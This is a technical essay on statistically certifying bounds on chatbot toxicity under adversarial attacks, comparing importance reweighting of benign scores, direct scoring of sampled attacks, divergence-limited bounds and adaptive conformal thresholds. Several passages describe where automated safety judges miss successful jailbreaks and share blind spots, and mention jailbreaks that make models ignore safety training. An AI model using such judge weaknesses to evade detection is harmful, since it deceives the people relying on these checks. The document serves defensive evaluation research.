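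In principle, the published bound covers high quantiles and tail averages as well as the median. The difficulty is that it subtracts the same amount everywhere. Suppose that 8,000 benign queries survive rejection sampling. The DKW margin is then 0.0137, and the lowered curve never rises above

1 − 0.0137 − ε/(1 − ε).

If this ceiling is below β, the curve never reaches β, and the bound on the β quantile is 1. The bound is informative only if

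ε/(1 − ε) ≤ 1 − β − 0.0137.

The right-hand side is 0.486 for the median, which allows an ε of up to about 0.33, but only 0.036 for the 95% quantile. The table also gives the limit that would apply if the scores had no sampling error. For the earlier example of mild and hostile queries, the last column shows how many benign queries and attacks the company would need to bring the bound below 1.

| Quantile | Largest ε, with 8,000 survivors | Largest ε, with no sampling error in the scores | Benign queries needed in the example, and as many attacks |
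|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 24,000 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 330,000 |
| 95% | 0.035 | 0.048 | 1.2 million |
| 99% | none | 0.0099 | 28 million |

These sample sizes are only enough to make the bound nontrivial, and a useful bound would need more. For the 99% quantile, the DKW margin alone is larger than the 1% of responses above the quantile, so the bound fails even if the company knows every weight exactly. The company would need about 15,000 survivors just to shrink the margin to 1%.

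Applying the company's 92.5% requirement to attacks would require an ε below 0.058. The Red Team experiment probably had an ε of at least 0.11, so the published correction almost certainly could not have bounded the 92.5% quantile, or even the 90% quantile. Zollo and colleagues may therefore have had to use the median, but they do not discuss the choice.

The midpoint refinement, ε/(2 − ε), doubles every limit on ε and so cuts the number of queries needed to roughly a quarter. Bounding the 95% quantile still takes about 300,000 queries of each kind.

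The same limit applies to tail averages. If the lowered curve stops short of 1, the bound must treat the missing share of responses as all scoring 1. With 8,000 survivors and perfectly known weights, the missing share is 1.37%. That is more than a quarter of the worst 5% of responses, so the bound on the average toxicity of that 5% is at least 0.27, even if every sampled response scored 0. An ε of just 0.02 raises this minimum to 0.68.

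### Bands that are tighter in the tail

Part of this problem comes from the DKW band, which is much wider than necessary in the upper tail and can be replaced with a better band. If the true distribution function F is continuous, its value at the i-th smallest of N scores follows a Beta distribution with parameters i and N − i + 1, for any chatbot. With 8,000 scores, the standard deviation of this value is about 0.0056 near the median but only 0.0011 near the 99% quantile. The DKW margin of 0.0137 is therefore about 2.5 standard deviations at the median and more than 12 at the 99% quantile.

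The Berk–Jones band removes this unevenness by measuring how unlikely each position's value would be under that position's Beta distribution and applying the same threshold at every position. The threshold is set so that all positions satisfy it together with probability 1 − δ. Snell and colleagues introduced a truncated version for companies that care only about the upper quantiles. It ignores the lower positions, so it can use a less extreme threshold for the rest.

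The difference is large for tail averages. In the image-recognition task described earlier, the average loss of the worst 10% of cases was about 0.21. The ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov band bounded it at 0.971, Berk–Jones at 0.453 and truncated Berk–Jones at 0.419. The tightest bound is still about twice the true value, but the sample was small.

For a single quantile chosen in advance, the company can use an even simpler method, which is to pick one position in the ranking and use the binomial distribution to check that its score is high enough to bound the quantile. Snell and colleagues found that this order-statistic bound was tighter than Berk–Jones on the 90% quantile (0.166 versus 0.179). With 8,000 scores, it bounds the 99% quantile by roughly the 99.2% quantile of the sample, while DKW gives no bound. Near the median it improves little on DKW, using about the 50.9% quantile of the sample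 instead of the 51.4% quantile.

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) bounds tail averages differently. The n scores the company already has divide the scale into n + 1 intervals. Suppose m new responses come from the same distribution, and count how many of their scores fall into each interval. Before anyone sees either set of scores, every possible list of counts is equally likely. With two old scores and two new ones, for example, each of the six possible lists has probability 1/6. The method moves every new score up to the top of its interval, calculates the tail average for each list, and takes a high quantile of these averages as its bound. When there are too many lists to go through, it samples them at random.

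Shi and colleagues compared this method with others on image and text tasks, using 200 scored examples and requiring 90% confidence. They measured the gap between the actual risk and the permitted level, since a large gap means a method is too cautious. On one image-recognition task, this method's gap for the average of the 85% to 95% quantiles was 0.066, compared with 0.309 for truncated Berk–Jones. The method of Chen and colleagues, whose guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit, met its target in about 84% of trials instead of the required 90%.

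The guarantee for tail averages is less secure than these results suggest. The proof relies on all lists of counts being equally likely, which is true only before the old scores are known. This doesn't affect the proof for a single quantile, because the lists rank in the same order whatever the scores are. For an average, the order can depend on the scores, so the proof fails. The guarantee may still hold, and the method met its target in 92.5% to 95.9% of trials for the average of the worst 20%. For a single quantile of the whole population, the method reduces to the order-statistic bound, so it offers a company nothing new.

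These bands reduce the sampling margin, but the larger problem is error in the weights, for which the company still has to subtract ε/(1 − ε) from the curve. The third column of the table shows the most any band could achieve. With a perfect band, bounding the 95% quantile would require an ε below 0.048 instead of 0.035, and bounding the 99% quantile would require one below 0.0099. For the average of the worst 5%, switching from DKW to Berk–Jones would lower the minimum bound from 0.27 to about 0.02 if the weights were known, but at an ε of 0.02 the minimum would still be about 0.43. Shi and colleagues also assume that old and new data come from the same distribution, and leave other cases to future work.

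### Handling weight error as a proportion

Some methods that reweight benign scores can still bound high quantiles. The published correction is a fixed amount, which the company must subtract whether half of the responses lie above the quantile or only 1%, so it is too large for high quantiles. The worst-case method from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* treats the error as a proportion instead. With this method, a 15% uncertainty in the weights increases the share of high-scoring responses by about 15%, which adds about 0.15 percentage points to a 1% share.

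In the example with 8,000 benign queries and 8,000 attacks, where the published correction could not bound any quantile, the worst-case method would keep about 1,740 queries. To certify a 99% quantile at the same 90% confidence level, the company needs a score that no more than 10 of the responses to those queries exceed. Allowing for the inflated weights, that score would typically be close to the true 99.5% quantile of responses to attacks.

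So high quantiles are hard to bound more because of the published correction than because the attacks are unscored. But the better result applies only to a quantile chosen beforehand, not to the whole curve. It also assumes that all queries within a bin have the same weight and draw equally toxic responses in both sets. Errors in those assumptions matter more at the 99% quantile than at the median, because a small group of unusually effective attacks could account for the entire top 1%.

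### Later experiments

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Red Team experiment on a 2025 or 2026 model. A repeat that bounded only the median would probably be of little use, because current chatbots are likely to refuse many of the queries in a 2022 dataset. A polite refusal has a toxicity score close to zero, so the median could be tiny even if the remaining responses were very toxic.

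Several later studies address related but different questions. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested whether giving more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one helps. One test used GPT-2's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, and they repeated it with a second model and a second toxicity classifier. Their system receives the score of each response soon after giving it and adjusts its threshold accordingly, whereas a company with unscored attacks has no such scores to use. They proved that this adjustment keeps the long-run rate of violations near the target whatever the weights are. The weights could still have made the thresholds sharper or prevented periods of frequent violations, but they brought no consistent gain over simpler methods, even in tests designed in advance to favour them.

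*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) deals with tail averages of toxicity under attack, also in a sequence of responses. Its experiment simulates an attack by selecting more toxic responses increasingly often. This changes the scores directly, not the queries, so the experiment cannot test whether the text of unscored attacks is enough to correct a bound.

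*BEAVER* (2025) certifies risk over a distribution of prompts that includes attacks, but it draws 300 prompts for each task and examines the model on them directly. In its privacy test, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models. A context counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an address from leaked Enron data.

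Liu and colleagues ran the nearest test of a certificate that uses unscored target queries and allows for error in the weights. They used scored answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to try to certify a system on unscored questions from NewsQA, which is based on news articles. Their procedure did not issue a certificate. This was probably the correct result, because they later estimated that none of the settings they tried would have kept the system's errors low enough while it answered the required share of questions.

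## The case for scoring a sample of attacks instead

A company that holds a collection of attacks can draw some at random, run the chatbot on them and score the responses. It can then bound the toxicity of those responses exactly as it did for benign queries. This requires no importance weights, and so no classifier, bins or smoothness constant. Because the calculation uses no benign scores, the benign set does not have to contain anything like the attacks, and a given query does not have to draw equally toxic responses in both sets.

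The guarantee still covers only attacks like those in the collection, but reweighting has the same limit, so direct scoring assumes strictly less. The scores must be independent, which the company can ensure by drawing the sample itself, at random. The bound is then valid for the collection as a whole, even if a red team writes dozens of near-copies of one query.

### How many scored attacks are enough

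The simplest upper bound on the β quantile is the highest score in the sample. It is too low only if all n scores fall below the quantile, which happens with probability at most βⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, the highest of 59 scores bounds the 95% quantile with 95% confidence. For the 99% quantile, the company needs 299 scores at the same confidence.

The table gives the smallest samples that can produce a bound below the top of the scale. The last column repeats the figures for the example with mild and hostile queries, which uses 90% confidence instead of 95%.

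| Quantile | Scored attacks, one quantile | Scored attacks, whole curve (DKW) | Published reweighting: benign queries, and as many attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 24,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 150 | 330,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 600 | 1.2 million |
| 99% | 299 | 15,000 | 28 million |

A company would usually want more than the minimum number of scores, because many good chatbots fail when the sample is small. With 39 scores, the company can certify that 92.5% of responses score at most 0.05, but only if none of the 39 exceeds that limit. A chatbot that exceeds the limit 2% of the time easily meets the requirement but would pass this test only 45% of the time. With 200 scores, up to eight may exceed the limit, and the same chatbot would pass 98% of the time.

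Two hundred scores also give a usable bound on the whole curve, with a DKW margin of 0.087. The published correction for weight error is already 0.111 when the widest weight interval, ε, is 0.1, and that doesn't include sampling error in the scores. In the red-team experiment, ε was probably at least 0.11. If so, about 100 scored attacks would have given a band at least as tight as the one Zollo and colleagues obtained from almost 79,000 queries.

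The worst-case method is a fairer comparison. In the example with mild and hostile queries, it certified a share of 62% from 8,000 benign queries and 8,000 unscored attacks, when the true share was 67%. Direct scoring would typically certify the same share, at the same 90% confidence, from about 175 scored attacks. Matching the worst-case method at the 99% quantile would take about 1,000 scored attacks.

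Choosing among several system prompts raises these numbers modestly. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) studies guardrails, models that decide whether to let a query through. It counts the labelled attacks that each candidate prompt wrongly allows, puts a Clopper–Pearson limit on the miss rate, and divides the permitted failure probability equally among the candidates. With the same division among 20 candidates, a company using the highest score to bound the 95% quantile would need 117 attacks instead of 59. The company can use the same 117 queries for all 20 prompts, but it has to score 2,340 responses.

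### Which scores are really missing

An attack can be unscored because the chatbot has never answered it, because no program has scored the answer, or because no person has. Zollo and colleagues give cost and objectionable content as reasons for missing scores, but these reasons do not apply equally to all three cases.

Generating a few hundred responses costs very little, but a company might still be unable to do it, for instance if the model's provider suspends accounts for sending such queries. Predicting the score from the query alone is a poor substitute. *RPRA* (2026) asked language models to predict, from only the query, how a judge would score their response. Accuracy varied widely between datasets, and the smaller models typically did no better than guessing. Accuracy improved, especially for the smaller models, when the models also saw the score they had most often received on that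 dataset.

A program can nearly always score a response once it exists. Detoxify scores toxicity in the narrow sense, and developers now use language models to judge harm more broadly. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) calls manual scoring of such responses "tedious and mentally taxing" and uses GPT-4 instead. Four experts checked a random 40% of the responses, and their judgements matched GPT-4's in over 93% of cases.

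Some judges decline to give a verdict. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of automatic safety judges, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no verdict on 8 of 200 responses. A cautious company would give such responses the maximum score of 1. That would hardly affect a bound on the median, but with 200 scores the bound on the 95% quantile is the fifth-highest score, so eight missing verdicts would raise it to 1.

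Human scores are the most likely to be missing, and machine scores do not always replace them. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, two people labeled the 200 responses. An automatic judge had confidently passed ten of the harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of those ten, the same one. These cases were unusually hard, so they reveal little about the judges' overall accuracy, but the result suggests that different judges miss some of the same harmful responses. Where the original judge had been unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful responses.

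The largest errors arise where judging harm takes expertise. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated evaluator with 600 human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of successful attacks. The miss rate was 11.4% for cyberattacks but 33% for biology. Even the human labellers checked only that a response was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, and did not verify its technical content. If a judge misses 23.6% of successes and raises no false alarms, a certified ceiling of 5% on the success rate by its labels corresponds to a ceiling of about 6.5% by human labels.

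Judges can also overestimate how often attacks succeed, which loosens an upper bound but does not invalidate it. According to *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), evaluation methods based on GPT-4 overestimate the success rate by 27% on average, partly because they count harmful text that does not give attackers what they asked for.

Some attacks can be scored properly only by people, or only by experts, but this is a problem for reweighting too, because it needs scored benign queries of the same kinds as the attacks. If annotators refuse to read responses about some subject, they will also refuse when the queries are benign. If only a virologist can judge an answer, a virologist must have judged the similar answers in the benign set. Cost is a more coherent reason not to score attacks, because a company may have already spent its budget on thousands of human scores, although direct scoring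 may need only a few hundred more.

### Checking machine scores against human ones

A bound computed from machine scores applies only to machine scores. *C-SafeGen* (2026), for example, explicitly defines the risk of a response through a guardrail model and certifies an upper limit on that risk. The company needs some human scores to make a claim about human judgement.

Chen and colleagues use human scores to set a cut-off on a machine score. For each prompt in a calibration set, the model writes a batch of candidate responses, and people rate all of them. Given a cut-off λ, the procedure keeps the candidates whose machine score is below λ and records the worst human score among them. Raising λ can only add candidates, so the recorded score never falls. For each λ, the procedure estimates the risk, for instance the average of the worst 10% of recorded scores, and adds a margin for sampling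 error to get an upper limit. It selects the highest λ for which the upper limit is within the target at that λ and at every lower one.

The human scores alone determine whether a cut-off is safe, so the guarantee holds however badly the machine score matches them. A poor machine score makes the system stricter, so the chatbot has to generate more responses before one falls below the cut-off. Chen and colleagues tested this using Detoxify in place of human raters. They tried three imperfect machine scores, which had rank correlations with Detoxify's scores of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78, and the average number of responses per prompt fell as the correlation rose. All three versions of the method met the targets, which were between 0.15 and 0.35. The version based on a normal approximation wasted the least, but only the other two, based on DKW and Berk–Jones, have finite-sample guarantees.

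The design saves little human labour at the start. The experiment used 6,000 calibration prompts with up to 32 candidate responses each, which could have required 192,000 ratings from people. It simulated the raters instead, which also avoided disagreement about what is toxic. Applying the method to attacks would require calibration prompts that are attacks too. The method suits a company that wants to filter responses to attacks and is willing to have people rate many such responses once.

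Prediction-powered inference does reduce the number of human ratings. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the method combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. To estimate the share of attack responses that people would call toxic, the company has a judge assess thousands of responses and people assess a few hundred, which the judge assesses as well. The estimate is

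judge's share in the large sample + (human share − judge's share) in the small sample.

The term in brackets removes the judge's bias, whatever its size. The estimate's precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose 20% of responses are toxic, and the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. With 200 human labels alone, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. Adding 10,000 judge labels reduces it to 1.8 points, about the same as using 500 human labels alone.

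A weak judge can make the estimate less precise. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied the method to chatbot win rates, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one chatbot's answer to another's. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference in 68.34% of cases. For a win rate near one half, with errors equally common in both directions, a judge this noisy would make the variance of the formula above about a quarter higher than with human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by scaling down the judge's contribution, but even with ideal scaling, 200 human labels plus the judge would be only about as precise as 230 human labels. The 2026 paper trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and uses those predictions to filter the judge's labels.

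Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address certification directly. They want to show that a failure rate is below a limit α, using perhaps 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They use the human labels to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable responses it flags. If the real failure rate were exactly α, the judge would flag a share of

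FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

The test certifies the model if the judge flags clearly fewer responses than this, with a margin for error in both sets of labels.

In tests on two collections of toxic or hateful comments and on SafeRLHF, a dataset for training safer chatbots, the procedure did better than human labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than both. Neither method matched a test given the judge's exact error rates, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in estimating those rates. The procedure handles only pass-or-fail judgements, but these are enough to check a quantile against a fixed limit.

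These methods help least when failures are rare. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which adding judge labels improves on human labels alone. If a model has a 0.5% failure rate and the limit is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of failures meets this condition only if its false positive rate is below about 0.2%. The guarantee also relies on normal approximations, so the stated error rate is exact only for large samples, and they warn that it may be less accurate when failures are rare. Prediction-powered inference has a similar problem. If 1% of responses are toxic and the judge misses a quarter of them, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 200 human labels will include none of the missed cases, and the correction will then not account for them. To bound a 99% quantile of human scores, the company may have to pay for the 299 human ratings.

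### Certificates for an attack distribution that someone has written down

The company can also write a procedure that generates attacks at random and certify the chatbot against those attacks. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for this purpose in *Lumos*. Each program defines a distribution of prompts and can generate as many independent prompts as the company wants. The company scores the chatbot's responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that are acceptable. In one application, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under the adversarial prompts they specified.

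*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies the same statistics to whole conversations, because a model that refuses a question asked alone may answer it later in a dialogue. For each of 68 scenarios involving cybercrime or chemical and biological harm, the researchers defined several distributions over sequences of questions. They sampled 50 conversations per distribution and had GPT-4o judge the responses. For the safest models in the chemical and biological scenarios, the median 95% interval for the probability of a catastrophic response was 0.1% to 10.6%. For DeepSeek-R1 in the cybercrime scenarios, one distribution gave a median interval of 72% to 94%.

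Fifty conversations are enough to expose a dangerous model, but they can't show that a model is safe, because the upper limit of the interval is still 7.1% even if none of them produces a catastrophic response. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out a weakness in the lower limit too, which is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful outputs. Sampling alone cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails too rarely to show up in the sample. After n clean responses, the one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean responses.

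*BEAVER* shows that such certificates can differ widely between models. In its toxicity test, the lower bound on the share of adversarial contexts that were risky was 83% to 90% for three models, including Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These bounds can establish that a model is risky, but they do not give the upper bound a deployer wants.

An attack distribution written as a program has some advantages over a red-team collection. Outsiders can inspect and dispute it, and the company can draw new attacks for every test, so developers cannot tune the chatbot to a fixed list. The program also draws each attack independently. But its author decides how common each kind of attack is, and real attackers may not follow those proportions.

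### When unscored attacks are still useful

A company that re-certifies its chatbot often saves work by reweighting only if it was going to rescore the benign set after each update anyway. The weights carry over when the chatbot changes, but the benign scores do not, and replacing them takes thousands of new responses, whereas scoring attacks directly takes a few hundred. Zollo and colleagues note that their guarantees for a model behind an API assume that nobody has modified it without the user's knowledge. Such a change invalidates old benign scores as well as old attack scores.

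Reweighting has an advantage when the chatbot stays the same and the attacks change. Suppose people have scored 8,000 responses and the mix of attacks shifts every week. The company can compute a new bound from the text of each week's attacks the same day, without new ratings. Direct scoring would require people to rate a new sample every week. If a machine score is good enough, this advantage disappears, because a program can score the new sample within minutes.

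Even here, benign queries may not be the best source of scores. A company that has scored some earlier attacks could reweight those instead. They are likely to resemble the new attacks more closely, so the weights would be smaller and rejection sampling would discard less. The company would still have to assume that a given query draws equally toxic responses in both weeks, but that assumption is easier to believe for one chatbot and two sets of attacks.

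### Scoring only the unfamiliar attacks

A mixed design uses benign scores where they are informative and pays for new ones elsewhere. The classifier that estimates the weights already ranks attacks by how unlike the benign queries they are. The company picks a cut-off on that ranking before it sees any scores. It reweights benign scores for the familiar attacks below the cut-off, and scores a random sample of the unfamiliar ones above it. If π is the share of attacks that are unfamiliar,

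F(t) = (1 − π) × F_familiar(t) + π × F_unfamiliar(t).

The company can estimate π precisely from unscored text, and a lower limit on each of the two distribution functions gives a lower limit on F.

Suppose that 5% of attacks are unfamiliar, and that reweighting certifies that at least 99.3% of responses to the rest score below some threshold. If the company scores none of the unfamiliar attacks, it has to assume that they all succeed, and it can certify only about 94% of responses overall. If it scores 44 unfamiliar attacks and every response is below the threshold, it can certify 99%. If it instead scored attacks drawn at random from all attacks, it would need 299 responses, all below the threshold, to certify 99%.

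The saving is greatest for high quantiles and expensive raters. In a second example, 20% of attacks are unfamiliar and reweighting certifies 97% of the rest. Adding 59 clean scores from the unfamiliar attacks certifies 96.6% overall, but 87 clean scores from a random sample of all attacks would certify the same share without weights. Combining reweighting with scoring also gives a lower confidence level for the same effort, because the failure probabilities of the parts add up.

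A company can use machine judges and still choose which items people score. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation fix the sampling scheme in advance, but recent extensions let earlier results guide which items people label next. The company could therefore send its raters the attacks on which the judge seems least reliable, provided it corrects for that selection. It should also have people score a few of the familiar attacks, because the text alone can't show whether attackers draw more toxic responses than ordinary users do with similar queries.

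## The case for bounds that need no attack sample

Direct scoring and reweighting cover only attacks like those in the company's collection, but the most harmful attacks may be written after the company runs its tests. If Zollo and colleagues are right that a truly adversarial distribution is hard to anticipate, that is a reason not to rely on any sample of attacks, scored or not.

A company can do without an attack sample in two ways. Before release, it can compute a bound that holds for every distribution of queries within some assumed distance of normal use. After release, it can keep correcting a threshold as scores of real responses come in.

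### A ceiling on the importance weights

Suppose the company assumes that no query is more than b times as likely under attack as in normal use. It doesn't need to know which queries become likelier. With M[·] again a mean over the benign population, and a given query drawing equally toxic responses in both sets, the share of attack responses that score above t is

M[w × 1(score > t)] ≤ b × M[1(score > t)].

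The right-hand side is b times the share of benign responses that score above t. To keep the attack share above t to at most 1 − β, the company therefore needs a t that at most (1 − β)/b of benign responses exceed. When b is 4, at most 50% of attack responses exceed a score that 12.5% of benign responses exceed, so the adversarial median is at most the benign 87.5% quantile. Similarly, 5% divided by 4 is 1.25%, so the adversarial 95% quantile is at most the benign 98.75% quantile. In the worst case for the median, attackers find the eighth of normal traffic that draws the most toxic responses and send those queries half the time.

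This calculation is the same as the crude baseline in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, except that it assumes a ceiling instead of estimating one from attack text. The last column of the table gives the fewest benign scores that can bound the adversarial 95% quantile below the top of the scale, at 95% confidence.

| Assumed ceiling, b | Benign quantile that bounds the adversarial median | Benign quantile that bounds the adversarial 95% quantile | Benign scores needed for the latter |
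|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 97.5% | 119 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 98.75% | 239 |
| 10 | 95% | 99.5% | 598 |
| 45 | 98.9% | 99.89% | 2,695 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.9995% | 600,000 |

The inequality holds for every distribution under the ceiling at once. Attackers can therefore study the chatbot, the benign scores and the published bound before they choose their queries, and the bound still holds if their distribution stays under the ceiling. A bound based on a sample of attacks may no longer hold if attackers change their queries in response to it, because the sample no longer represents what they send.

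Bounds that need no attack sample are looser. In the example with mild and hostile queries, the largest weight really is 4, and 88% of benign responses score 0.01 or less. From 8,000 benign scores, the company could certify that at least about 49.5% of attack responses score 0.01 or less, just short of the half it needs to bound the median. The true share is 67%. In the example with provocations, where the largest weight is 45, it could certify a share of at most 2%, while the true share is 46%.

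### Limits on the average shift

A single unusual query can have a weight above the ceiling, so statisticians often limit the average of a function of the weights instead. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses f-divergences, which have the form M[f(w)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Taking f(w) = w ln w gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(w) = ½(w − 1)² gives a version of the χ² divergence. Both are zero when attacks have the same distribution as normal use, and they grow as the weights move away from 1. The company picks a limit ρ and looks for a bound that holds for every attack distribution whose divergence from normal use is at most ρ.

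That is an infinite set of distributions, but finding the worst one takes only a small calculation. For a threshold t, all that matters is whether a response scores above it. Let u be the benign share at or below t, and z the share under attack. Reducing each response to a yes or no cannot increase the divergence, so

u × f(z/u) + (1 − u) × f((1 − z)/(1 − u)) ≤ ρ.

The smallest z that satisfies this is the share the company can guarantee under attack. For the χ² version it is

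z = u − √(2ρu(1 − u)),

or zero if that is negative. (The paper prints this formula for (w − 1)², but it belongs to half of that function.) The company then looks for the u at which z reaches the level it wants. As Cauchois and colleagues prove, the answer is always an ordinary benign quantile at a raised level, and the level depends on f and ρ but not on the chatbot. To allow for sampling error, the company can lower the benign curve by the DKW margin first.

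The company can also apply the limit to the distribution of scores instead of the distribution of queries. The bound then covers any change in the queries, in the responses to a given query, or in both, so it does not need the covariate shift assumption. A ceiling does not need that assumption either.

The table compares four limits, using the example of mild and hostile queries. Each limit is set to its true value, as if the company knew exactly how far attacks differ from normal use.

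| What the company assumes | Benign quantile that bounds the adversarial median | Benign quantile that bounds the adversarial 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| No weight above 4 | 87.5% | 98.75% |
| χ² divergence at most 1.125 | 91.6% | 99.89% |
| KL divergence at most 0.83 | 95.0% | all but about one response in a billion |
| Total variation distance at most 0.6 | none | none |

For total variation, the company subtracts the distance from the benign share (*When Environments Shift*, 2026), so a distance of 0.6 leaves at most 40%. The other averages can still bound a median, but they bound the upper tail poorly. A KL limit of 0.83 allows a response that occurs once in a billion benign cases to make up 5% of attack cases, because the logarithm grows so slowly that even a huge weight adds little to the average.

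Of the four, only total variation allows attacks that never occur in normal use, and it assumes that all of them succeed. The other three rule out such attacks, which is awkward because the original argument was that attackers find what nobody has seen before.

### Unscored attacks with a worst case for the scores

Much of the looseness comes from guarding against every possible change in the queries. A company with unscored attacks can observe that change and assume the worst case only for what it cannot observe. Ai and Ren (2024) take this approach in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*. They estimate importance weights with a classifier, and they let the distribution of scores for any given query differ between the benign and attack sets by an f-divergence of at most ρ.

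For each query, the calculation above turns the benign share of scores at or below t into a guaranteed share under attack. This function is convex, so its average over attack queries is at least its value at the reweighted benign share. The company can therefore reweight its benign scores as before and use a somewhat higher quantile as its bound. With a KL limit of 0.01, the 57% quantile of the reweighted scores bounds the median under attack, and the 97.5% quantile bounds the 95% quantile under attack.

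In the running example, 67% of the reweighted scores are 0.01 or less, which is above the required 57%. If the weights were known and there were no sampling error, the company could therefore certify a median of 0.01 even if the responses had changed by that much. A single KL limit on queries and responses together would have to be about 0.84. The company would then need 95% of benign responses to score 0.01 or less, but only 88% do.

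Ai and Ren found the same contrast in simulations with 50 input variables, 2,000 source cases and 2,000 target cases. They changed the inputs, and they changed the relation between inputs and outcomes by a KL divergence of 0.01. Intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained fewer if they ignored the shift or corrected only for the change in inputs. Intervals from the method of Cauchois and colleagues contained far more than 90% but were often infinitely long. Ai and Ren's own intervals contained close to 90% when they set ρ to the true value.

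They also predicted whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000, using census data from New York. Reweighting for differences such as age and occupation helped but fell short of the 80% target, evidently because people with the same recorded characteristics had different incomes in the two states. The combined method roughly met the target for a wide range of ρ.

The guarantee is weaker than the one the company wants for toxicity. Like Joshi and colleagues' guarantee, it holds only on average, and it weakens in proportion to the average error in the weights. A second version of the method also models the scores directly. Its error depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the score model, so it is small if either is accurate.

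### Who chooses the limit

All of these bounds depend on b or ρ, and neither can be determined from benign scores alone. Ai and Ren suggest choosing a value using knowledge of the application or a small set of scored target cases, or reporting results for a range of values.

The company lacks scored target cases. With a few hundred, it could bound toxicity directly. Those cases could still help set a limit for future attacks, but the company would then be relying on an attack sample again.

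Cauchois and colleagues propose setting the limit from source data alone. They look for slices of the feature space where the current threshold does worst, considering only slices that hold at least a minimum share of the data, then raise the threshold until it works there too. They reason that future data could easily shift by as much as current data already vary. For a chatbot, a slice might be the benign queries whose embeddings lie in a certain direction. Restricting attention to a quarter of the queries gives each of them a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of 0. This is therefore a milder version of the ceiling, in which attackers can choose only from recognisable groups.

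In the running example, the hostile fifth of the benign queries is such a slice. Of the responses to them, 60% score 0.01 or less, so a company that found this slice could accept 0.01 as a bound on the median. To find slices in many dimensions, Cauchois and colleagues either try random directions and require the threshold to work for most of them, or use regression to look for the direction in which scores rise fastest. They call the methodology "well-motivated, but still heuristic". They had natural changes in mind, such as new test images collected by other researchers using the same procedure as for the old ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image benchmarks, had dropped by 3% to 15% on such images. A company can reasonably use variation among its ordinary customers as evidence about next year's customers, but that variation is poor evidence about people searching for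 a weakness.

Knowledge of the application does not help much with attackers either, and it may count against a low ceiling. Suppose one widely shared jailbreak, a text that gets a model to ignore its safety training, makes up 1% of attacks and appears once in a million benign queries. Its weight is 10,000. Even without an attack sample, a ceiling of 4 is implausible if attackers copy and paste jailbreaks.

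Putting the limit on scores avoids this problem, since a failed jailbreak does not change the distribution of scores much. But then the company is assuming that toxic responses are at most, say, four times as common under attack as in normal use, which means assuming how often attacks can succeed when that is what it set out to measure.

The most defensible option is to report the largest limit at which the chatbot still passes and let readers judge whether that limit is realistic. With 8,000 benign scores in the running example, the company could say that the median stays at or below 0.01 provided no query is more than 3.96 times as likely under attack as in benign use. This is useful for comparing two chatbots on the same benign queries, since the one with fewer toxic responses passes at a higher limit. It won't reassure anyone who thinks some queries are thousands of times as likely under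 attack.

### Correcting the threshold as scores arrive

A company that can score its chatbot's responses after release doesn't need to assume any limit. Gibbs and Candès showed how in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Before each response, the system sets a threshold for its score, typically a quantile of recent scores. A violation occurs if the response scores above the threshold. If the company wants violations in a share α of cases, the system begins with the 1 − α quantile and then adjusts the level after every response:

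α(next) = α(now) + γ × (α − violation),

where "violation" is 1 or 0 and γ is a step size. The next threshold is the 1 − α(next) quantile. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, each violation lowers the working level by 0.018, which raises the threshold, and each response without one raises the level by 0.002. The two movements balance when there is one violation for every nine other responses, which is the 10% the company asked for.

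The proof needs no probability theory. Adding up the updates over T responses gives

violation rate − α = (first level − last level)/(γT).

The working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the system sets the threshold above every possible score, so the next response cannot be a violation and the level must rise. If it goes above 1, the threshold is below every score, so the next response must be a violation and the level must fall. As a result, the violation rate in the example differs from 10% by at most 46/T. After 4,600 responses, the rate is within one percentage point of the target. This holds even if attackers see every threshold and choose their queries accordingly.

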